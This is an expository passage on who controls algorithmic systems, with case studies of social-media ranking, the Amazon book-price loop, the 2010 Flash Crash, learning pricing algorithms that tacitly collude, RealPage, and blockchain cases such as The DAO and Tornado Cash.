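Other harms might persist after any change to the ranking. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a simulated social network whose users were language models with the backgrounds of real American survey respondents. The simulated users could post, repost and follow each other. No trained algorithm predicted what each would like, though widely reposted messages were more likely to reach strangers. Even so, the users sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from more extreme users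 spread further. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, most of which helped only modestly. One of them, a chronological feed, made attention more equal but increased the advantage of extreme users.

Their explanation is a feedback loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, the reposts bring its author new followers, and the author's next post starts with a larger audience. This resembles what Gauthier and colleagues suspect happens on X, where past exposure keeps affecting users through the accounts they follow. But the simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment on people. Language models learn partly from text that people wrote on social media, so they may simply reproduce its faults. The simulation shows that a platform could have these harms without sophisticated ranking, but the Facebook documents give good reason to think ranking can make them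 worse.

### Reranking from the outside

Someone who doesn't own X can still change what its users see, if those users agree. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this with 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each volunteer's feed before it appeared. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down for some volunteers and up for others.

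The volunteers rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100. Their feelings warmed by about two points when hostile posts were moved down, and cooled by a similar amount when those posts were moved up. The effect is small, but Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from switching on X's whole algorithm.

Like the biologist at the ants' nest entrance, Piccardi and colleagues needed access to the system but no authority over it. They had less control than an owner, however. The extension worked only for people who installed it, and it gave no one a reason to make their posts less hostile. X could also disable the extension by redesigning its site.

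### What Zuckerberg and Musk could control

Zuckerberg clearly meets the test of setting the goal. He chose what Facebook's product managers should pursue in 2018 and kept that goal when his staff questioned it. Users influenced the result in ways he did not intend, because a political party could use Facebook's goal for its own purposes by learning to provoke comments. Musk had similar authority at X, but there is little public evidence about what goal his engineers were pursuing in 2023.

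Both owners could influence what happened on their platforms, but some results were much easier to achieve than others. An owner can reliably raise or lower the ranking of a category that software can recognise, such as news or one man's posts. Making a discussion less angry is harder, because the people in it adapt to every new ranking weight. Neither owner had full control by Dennett's definition, but both had far more than any user. Facebook's most damaging delays came from a reluctance to give up engagement.

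Either company could stop ranking posts and return everyone to a chronological feed. Facebook has tried this on some of its users, and according to an internal presentation that Cameron and colleagues quote, "usage and engagement immediately drops". That drop gives a company a strong reason to avoid the change. The change also wouldn't remove all of the algorithm's influence if people go on following the accounts it introduced to them.

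The owners are worst at predicting the effects of their changes. Zuckerberg correctly predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook in 2018, but he did not publicly predict that political parties would turn negative. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Yet one employee foresaw the problem with emoji reactions using only common sense about what controversial posts do, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

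## Automated trading and pricing

Zuckerberg and Musk could change the ranking for everyone on their platforms, but a seller or trader in a market usually controls only its own prices and orders. Many now leave those decisions to software. When several of these programs react to one another, prices can reach levels that none of the programs' owners intended.

The simplest example is the pricing of a textbook on Amazon. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, but the only two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

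### Two sellers and a fly

Two outside sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had listed the new copies. Eisen followed their prices from 8 to 18 April, as January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) recounts, and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made it slightly the cheaper of the two. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

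0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 27 per cent. If bordeebook's copy starts at $100, the prices go like this:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 10 | $848.51 | $1,078.11 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

The number of rounds from $100 to the eventual peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(236,986.56) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52

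or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen's figures fit this rate very well. Ten daily rounds would raise bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to within $50 of the price it reached on 18 April.

Each rule is reasonable by itself. Shops often undercut a rival by a fraction, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it didn't own the book (quoted in Druett, 2011). If someone ordered it, bordeebook would have to buy profnath's copy and still cover its costs. The prices grew exponentially only because the two factors multiply to more than 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly. Ant foraging has a similar threshold, since it grows only when each returning ant triggers more than one departure.

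Either seller could have ended the loop at any time by entering a new price. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath eventually noticed and did so. Profnath controlled both prices, because bordeebook's rule would lower its price when profnath's fell, just as it had raised it when profnath's rose. The loop lasted because nobody was checking the prices, and it did little harm because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

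### Five minutes in May

On 6 May 2010 a much larger loop ran through the American stock market, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. An official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), reconstructs what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote it together with staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

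The 2010 flash crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the summary of the SEC and CFTC report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The report did not name the group, which others identified as Waddell & Reed.

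The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's total trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had just changed hands, it would sell 1,800 in the next minute, and if 60,000 had, it would sell 5,400. This approach is sensible as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But a lot of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long.

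In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade to see how much high-frequency traders could absorb. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 1,500. A single fund wanted to sell 75,000. Most of those had to go to investors who would keep them or to arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

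The high-frequency traders at first accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, which pushed the price down further. Then they began trading mostly with one another. In the roughly 15 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Under the fund's 9 per cent rule, that volume would require the fund to sell another 2,430 contracts, even though the trading brought almost no new demand.

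By then the E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, including 1.7 percentage points in the last 15 seconds. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts that morning to fewer than 1,050. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sales would carry the price outside a set range, which was then six index points either way. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied, and about ten minutes later it was back where it had been before the plunge.

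The fund's orders alone cannot explain the fall, because its program sold more than twice as fast while the price was recovering. It sold roughly 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and 40,000 in the six minutes after it, stopping at about 2:51. The same fund had also made an equally large sale within the previous year, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the report, argues in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that what mattered was how the order changed other traders' behaviour over the next few minutes.

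Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings rose and fell with prices during the crash in much the same way as on the previous three days, whereas the market makers' pattern changed. This suggests that a crash can happen without the fastest programs doing anything unusual. The high-frequency traders may still have contributed to it, because trading that is harmless on an ordinary day may do damage when buyers are scarce.

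### When each firm has its own brake

Just as the E-mini started to recover, many individual shares collapsed. The firms that normally stood ready to buy them had their own safeguards, which paused their trading when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Many firms decided to trade less or not at all.

Berman was struck by the case of Procter & Gamble, whose shares went from 23 per cent down on the day to 36 per cent down in a minute, though nothing had happened to the company. He thought just $25 million of buying might have halted the fall at the higher price. Some shares ran out of serious buyers and traded at a penny, because market makers had left token offers at absurd prices to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per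 cent away from those at 2:40.

Each firm's pause protected that firm, but it also removed a buyer from the market. Berman compared the result to a stadium where everyone can see if they all stand or all sit, but not everyone can if half stand and half sit. The exchange's pause in the E-mini, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and gave both a chance to enter new orders.

The five-second pause is a less certain cause of the recovery than the regulators' account implies. In *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out that reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later while prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This may have brought back traders who had stopped because they didn't trust their data. But the feed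 began marking the trades just after the pause, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that it might not have done so without the pause.

### The trader in London

In 2015 American authorities accused a Londoner, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause the crash. Sarao used a program to place four to six very large orders to sell E-minis, always at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and to move them as the market moved. He placed them to make other traders expect heavy selling, so that he could profit when the price dropped, and he didn't want anyone to accept them. This practice is called spoofing.

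CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports Sarao's admission that on the day of the 2010 flash crash his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders on the book. He also admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which the agency links to the disappearance of buyers and so to the crash. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In a separate criminal case he pleaded guilty, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

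An admission in a settlement is poor evidence about what moved a market. Sarao knew what he had intended and what orders he had placed, but he could know no better than anyone else what the rest of the market would have done without them. Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect of his orders using complete order records, timed to the millisecond. They found the imbalance that Sarao's orders would produce, but imbalances so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices in their data. They conclude that he is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

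Sarao's program withdrew its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest fall began, so they were not pushing the price down during the plunge itself. But they had been there for much of the day, while buyers were thinning out. Aldrich and colleagues also admit that they can't rule out a hidden effect, since some firms' programs may have been searching the far end of the order book for signals. Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly more fragile, but it seems a stretch to say that he caused the crash.

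### What a circuit breaker leaves alone

The CME's five-second pause is a small example of a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. No market-wide breaker was triggered on 6 May, because the index had not fallen far enough. Within weeks the SEC approved breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced these with moving price bands, which prevent trades outside the band but let trading continue inside it.

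A circuit breaker controls when people can trade, and sometimes at what prices, but it doesn't change how much they think a share is worth. In Seoul, trading stops for 20 minutes if the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8 per cent below the previous close and stays there for a minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported such a halt on 26 June, the fifth that year, after investors sold large technology shares. UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026), relaying The Rio Times, describes another on 15 October, when the index still finished the day 7.57 per cent down.

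The right remedy for a fall in prices depends on its cause. If prices drop because programs are reacting to each other's trades, a short break in trading gives people time to notice that nothing has happened to justify the fall. But investors who have changed their minds about technology companies will still want to sell 20 minutes later. Berman similarly said that price limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

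Circuit breakers are meant to interrupt feedback loops, but they can also start a small one before they go off. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model and found that prices become much more volatile as a market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They call this the "magnet effect" and report that market data support it. Presumably some investors rush to sell while they still can.

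### Programs that learn not to undercut

Pricing programs can also cause less visible trouble than a crash. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in the *American Economic Review* in which two simulated firms sold similar products. A separate program set each firm's price, with the sole goal of maximizing that firm's profit. The programs had access to past prices but had no other way to communicate.

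They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it might charge, given the prices both firms charged last time. After each period it updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [ profit + δ · max Q(s′, p′) ]

- s is the pair of prices from the last period and p is the price the program has just charged.
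- α is how far one new result shifts the old estimate.
- δ is the value of a dollar next period compared with a dollar now, which was 0.95 in the main experiment.
- s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is the estimate for the best price p′ to charge next.

Suppose the old estimate is 100, α is 0.15, the firm earns 10 and the best estimate for the next period is 95. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.95 × 95), or about 100.04, so the program now rates this price slightly higher. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest estimate. Occasionally it tries one at random, but less often as time goes on.

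The programs usually ended up charging prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from what competing firms would earn to what a monopoly would earn. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again over the next several periods.

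This retaliation is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a period at high prices. A firm that undercuts earns 15 in the first period, then 4 and 6 while its rival retaliates, after which both return to 10. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, undercutting is worth 15 + 3.8 + 5.4, or 24.2, over the three periods, while keeping the price high is worth 10 + 9.5 + 9.0, or 28.5. Two managers who agreed on such a scheme would be breaking the law, but here nobody made an agreement, and the researchers had not programmed the algorithms to retaliate.

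There are good reasons not to apply this directly to real shops. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, in a market where customers and costs hardly changed. No firm would accept so much costly experimentation, though it could train a program in a simulation first. With three or four firms, prices were still above the competitive level, but by less.

There is evidence from real firms in Germany, where petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in about 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in habits that software would alter, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. In places with only two stations, profit margins rose by 28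 per cent when both appeared to adopt the software, according to the 2020 version of the study, but did not rise when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear.

Stations with no local rivals gained nothing, which counts against the idea that the software was just better at judging demand. The delay is what we would expect if the programs had to learn. But the researchers inferred who used the software and never saw how it worked, so this is strong evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but only suggestive evidence that it does so the way Calvano's programs did.

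### One program for many landlords

Rivals may also use pricing software from the same company. RealPage, an American firm, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years the software used private lease data from competing landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords were using the software to align their rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

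The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. By then, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay about $140 million in total to settle a separate lawsuit by renters, also without admitting liability.

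States have passed laws on the same problem. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressing others to adopt its recommended prices. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents since December 2025, and RealPage challenged that law in court, arguing that it limits free speech.

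RealPage is a relatively easy target for a law because it is an intermediary with a product that can be redesigned. Two petrol stations that each run their own software on public prices are harder to target. They share no program and have made no agreement, and neither state's law clearly covers them. A court could hardly order the stations to ignore each other's prices, since firms also watch their rivals' prices in order to compete.

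### Who controls a price

People set the goals of all these programs, but each goal covered only one firm. The mutual fund wanted to sell its contracts, the high-frequency traders wanted to make money without holding many contracts, and nobody wanted the E-mini to lose 5 per cent in under five minutes. Calvano and colleagues told each program to maximise its own firm's profit. Collusion would satisfy that goal because high prices raise both firms' profits, though the researchers had not asked for collusion.

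A participant's power to steer a market depends on how many others are in it. With one rival following a fixed rule, profnath could set both prices at any level it liked. A fund with $4.1 billion to sell could push the E-mini down but couldn't hold it at a chosen level or bring it back up. Sarao could move prices enough to profit on many days, but Dennett's definition of control requires much more than that. RealPage comes closest to an operator like Google or Meta because it can change its recommendations for many landlords at once, though landlords can refuse them and tenants can live elsewhere.

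Anyone who knew both sellers' rules could have predicted the price of the fly book with simple arithmetic, but the minute of the Flash Crash was not predictable in this way because it depended on the programs of all the firms, and each firm kept its program secret. The exchange's engineers had still expected chains of automatic sales to happen eventually, so they had built the pause, which could stop trading in the E-mini without anyone understanding why the price was falling. Regulators investigating the cause needed three months just to assemble the records from the stock exchanges.

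## Blockchain protocols without an operator

The Chicago exchange could pause the E-mini because the market ran on the exchange's computers. Some financial services now run on thousands of computers owned by unconnected people, and their creators have told judges that nobody operates them. One American appeals court largely agreed, but a jury still convicted one of the creators.

### Programs on a shared record

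A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many independent computers, called nodes, each keep an identical copy of it. On Ethereum, people known as validators put up the platform's currency, ether, as security and take turns adding a block of new transactions every 12 seconds. The nodes check each block against common rules and reject any that breaks them.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It has an address, can hold money, and runs when someone sends it a transaction. A simple one might issue a concert ticket to anyone who pays it one ether. Many smart contracts give some account the power to replace their code. If no account ever had that power, or if its holders have permanently given it up, the contract is immutable, meaning that even its author cannot change it.

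A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its voting rules, and often its money, in smart contracts. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy and sell. One token usually gives one vote, so richer members can buy more votes. When a proposal passes, the contracts can carry it out without a director's signature.

### The theft that Ethereum reversed

The first famous DAO was an investment fund called The DAO. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people paid in ether then worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence. On 17 June, an attacker began to drain the fund by exploiting a mistake in the order of the instructions in its code.

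When a member withdrew money, The DAO's contract looked up her balance, sent the ether, and only then set the balance to zero. But sending ether to another smart contract also makes that contract run, and the attacker's contract requested another withdrawal each time it was paid. If it was owed 10 ether, The DAO sent 10, received the new request, still found a balance of 10, and sent 10 more. Setting the balance to zero before sending the ether would have prevented this. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

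In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft, because The DAO's terms made its code the final authority. Most people in Ethereum were not persuaded. For several weeks, The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether, and Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. A change like this, which older versions of the software reject, is called a hard fork.

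The developers couldn't make anyone install the new version. They held an advisory vote weighted by how much ether each voter owned. About 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, though voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. The developers then made the fork the default setting in Ethereum's main program. Most miners, who then did the validators' job, accepted it, and the fork moved the money on 20 July. A minority carried on with the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen ether.

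So a group of people overrode a contract that no single person could change, but such attempts don't always succeed. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract on which many digital wallets depended, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Parity, the company behind the wallets, wanted a similar rescue but never got enough support. This kind of control exists only while developers, validators and the exchanges that trade the currency agree to use it.

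### What people ran at Tornado Cash

Anyone can read Ethereum's transaction record, so a person who learns that an address is yours can follow your money. Tornado Cash hides the trail by pooling equal deposits from many users. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched it with other contributors in 2019.

Suppose a user wants to move 100 ether. Her software creates a secret number and sends the pool her money along with a scrambled version of the secret, which the pool adds to a public list. Later she gives the pool a new address and a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without revealing which one. A one-time marker derived from her deposit prevents her from withdrawing twice. The pool then pays 100 ether to the new address. If five people have deposited, an observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing which deposit her withdrawal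 came from. With thousands of depositors, the chance is far smaller.

The new address needs ether to pay the network's fee, but sending ether from the user's old address would reveal the link between the two. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the network's fee and deducting it, along with a fee of their own, from the withdrawal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals judge Don Willett (2024) gives a simplified example in which a network fee of 1 ether and a relayer's fee of 2 leave the user with 97 of the original 100.

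In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the pools. They installed the cryptographic keys for checking the proofs, then surrendered the account that could have replaced those keys. Willett credits the change to a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, though strictly the ceremony only produced the keys. It combined the participants' random contributions so that nobody could forge a withdrawal unless all of them colluded. After surrendering the account, the founders announced a DAO with its own token, TORN. By then, people had very different amounts of power over the different parts of Tornado Cash.

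| Part | Who could change it or withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Pools | Nobody with a special key |
| Website | Whoever maintained and hosted it, at first the founders |
| Relayers | The third parties who ran them |
| Register of relayers, which collected fees | Token holders, by voting |
| Voting contract | Token holders who had locked up their TORN |

In May 2023 an attacker hid malicious code in a proposal to the DAO. After the proposal passed, he gave himself 1.2 million votes, well over the roughly 700,000 everyone else held. This gave him control of the DAO and let him take the TORN that its members had locked up, but he had no access to the ether in the pools. He later handed control back.

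### Property that nobody can own

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, banned dealings with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. That November it issued a new order that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. The tracing firm Elliptic estimated in 2022 that roughly $7 billion had passed through Tornado Cash in total, of which about $1.5 billion was criminal. The authorities' claim that criminals laundered more than $7 billion through it, reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, therefore seems too high.

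The website went offline, and companies through which many people connect to Ethereum blocked the pools' addresses. Many validators also began leaving Tornado Cash transactions out of their blocks. At the end of 2022, perhaps three-quarters of blocks were produced this way, which delayed the transactions only briefly. If each block has a one in four chance of accepting a transaction, the average wait is four blocks, or 48 seconds. To keep a transaction out for good, almost every validator would have to leave it out, or a majority would have to reject any block that contained it.

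Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Their appeal concerned a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, writing for a three-judge panel, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the North Koreans whom OFAC was trying to block could still withdraw their money.

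The Treasury replied that its regulations count contracts and services as property. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. A legal contract needs at least two parties, and no one remained to be the second party here. He also did not think the pools were a service, since they involve no human effort and are more like a tool. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, but Willett found that the fees in evidence came from the register of relayers.

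Willett's legal conclusion seems sound, but he overstates the technical point by calling the code "uncontrollable". Every transaction that uses a contract needs a validator to include it, although he writes that smart contract accounts "do not require validators". With enough support from the nodes, validators could also empty a pool, as happened to The DAO's contracts in 2016. That power belongs to Ethereum's participants as a group, so it does not make the pools Tornado Cash's property.

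The ruling protects only code that its makers can no longer control. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their services, and the reasoning does not seem to cover them. Developers therefore have an odd incentive to give up the ability to fix their mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation instead requires a DAO's contracts to be open to amendment.

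OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), government lawyers told the trial court that the case was moot. The judge disagreed and, the following month, barred the government from enforcing the old sanctions. OFAC's notice of removal (2025) keeps Semenov on the list as an individual, even though his code can't be sanctioned.

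### The case against Roman Storm

American prosecutors charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, to launder money and to violate sanctions. On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted him on the first charge and could not agree on the other two.

Much of the argument was about control. CCN's *Roman Storm Walks Free* summarises the defence's case that after deploying the code, the founders had no say in how people used it. Prosecutors pointed to what the founders did beyond writing the code. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, they paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits, while Storm knew that it was moving criminal money. The release presents that as proven, though the jury never agreed on the laundering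 charge.

In April 2022, after the FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for a huge theft from the Ronin network, the founders made the website refuse addresses on the sanctions list. But a thief could first send the money to a new address, or use the pools without the website. The founders could therefore make laundering less convenient, and could have done more to hinder it, but they could not have shut the thieves out.

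At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that this could be. The defence relied on a Supreme Court ruling about an internet provider whose customers pirated music, arguing that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. Prosecutors answered that Storm had kept updating the service and collecting fees, as Crypto Valley Journal reports. One prosecutor also implied that people whose money had mixed with criminals' money might be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. On that view, users like Almeida could be liable.

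On 25 August 2026, the judge moved Storm's retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027, but she had still not ruled on his request for an acquittal (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). His existing conviction carries up to five years in prison. A Dutch court went further in May 2024, convicting Pertsev of money laundering and sentencing him to 64 months. The presiding judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design", which is hard to reconcile with what the six American plaintiffs used it for.

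### Handing the keys to the token holders

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran a service that let customers bet on cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In 2021 the founders transferred control of it to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. One of them told the DAO's members that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be able to do nothing, because the community would have everything.

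The CFTC, one of the two agencies that investigated the Flash Crash, sued Ooki DAO itself in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading platform. It had to show that there was someone to sue, so it argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a voluntary group without a charter whose members pursue a common purpose. A token holder joined the association by voting with her tokens, according to the order quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented, objecting that this made people liable for taking part in governance, whatever they had voted for, while letting off holders who stayed silent.

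The agency had delivered its lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody came to court. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who appeared for the DAO would have identified themselves as a member, and perhaps one who could be made to pay. On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment. The CFTC (2023) reports that he held the DAO to be a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and banned it from trading. He also ordered it, and any company hosting its website, to take the site down. In a separate order, the agency found the founders liable both for running bZeroX and as members of the DAO.

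A default judgment is weak precedent because no one argues the other side. But a better defence could not have fixed the flaw in the founders' plan. They had moved the power to change the service from two people to a larger group, whereas the Tornado Cash founders had destroyed their power over the pools. If token holders can change a service, people still control it, even if they are hard to find.

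Private plaintiffs have gone further, claiming that token holders are partners. Under American law, people who carry on a business together for profit can form a general partnership without registering it or even meaning to, and each partner may have to pay all of its debts. If token holders are partners, a person with $100 of tokens could in principle owe millions. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of bZx's developers into giving away his keys and stole about $55 million from the service that became Ooki. In March 2023 a federal judge in California let the victims' lawsuit proceed, finding it plausible that people who held the governance token were partners.

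A second Californian judge was more selective in November 2024. Lido lets people pool their ether to earn a share of what validators earn. An investor who lost money on Lido's token sued its DAO and four investment firms. The judge let the case go ahead against the DAO and three of the firms, which had allegedly taken a meaningful part in running Lido, but dismissed the claims against the fourth. Both rulings came early, when judges must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither establishes that any token holder is a partner. The Lido ruling better reflects who has power, because a small holder who has never voted has about as little say over a DAO as one viewer has over YouTube.

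### What the word "decentralised" covers

The law professor Angela Walch thinks courts and regulators should distrust the word "decentralised". In *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019), she argues that people use it both for a network that runs on many computers and for one in which nobody has much power, and that they shift from the first meaning to the second. The word then shields those who do hold power from liability, much as a company shields its shareholders from its debts.

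One of Walch's examples comes from Bitcoin. In September 2018 a few developers learned of a flaw that could have let miners create coins from nothing. They released a fix but at first told the public only about a less serious part of the problem, so that nobody would exploit the rest before enough computers had updated. This was probably wise, but it meant that a handful of people made a decision in secret on behalf of everyone who owned bitcoin. Walch has argued elsewhere that such developers should owe users some of the duties that trustees owe to the people whose money they manage.

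Defenders of neutral code reply that developers can only propose changes, which users are free to refuse, as the supporters of Ethereum Classic did. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, argues that publishing software is speech and that someone who never holds other people's money does not transmit it. The American government accepts part of this argument. Treasury guidance from 2019 distinguishes people who supply anonymising software from those who run an anonymising service, and after Storm's conviction a Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

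This is a good defence of someone who publishes a program and walks away, but a much weaker one of people who collect fees, run the website or choose the default setting during an emergency. Walch's argument is also limited, because being able to rally a network in a crisis doesn't give developers day-to-day control of it. The Parity owners' funds, for example, stayed frozen.

The dispute revived after thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked services to block them. The request covered the network of computers that controls THORChain, a service for swapping one cryptocurrency for another. Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* reports that more than $600 million of the stolen money went through THORChain anyway, though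 some may have been counted twice. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford had said that the protocol cannot censor individual transactions. Mint's *The shadowy crypto services helping the Binance hackers launder stolen billions* cites Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at a firm that traces cryptocurrency, who says that THORChain is highly centralised and that "the decentralized terminology" is a cloak.

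THORChain's operators, of whom there are about 100, have partial control over it. They can stop trading for everybody, but Barraford may be right that the code has no switch for blocking a single thief. In January 2025, when THORChain's lending service could not pay its debts, the operators voted to suspend it. A month later, after a theft from another exchange, Bybit, they disagreed about whether a theft was reason enough to stop trading. A few voted to halt trading in ether, and others quickly reversed the halt.

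### A goal fixed in advance

Tornado Cash's founders set the goal of its pools when they wrote them, and nobody has been able to change it since 2020. Token holders can vote only on the parts around the pools. In Ooki and Lido, by contrast, token holders could keep making decisions about the business.

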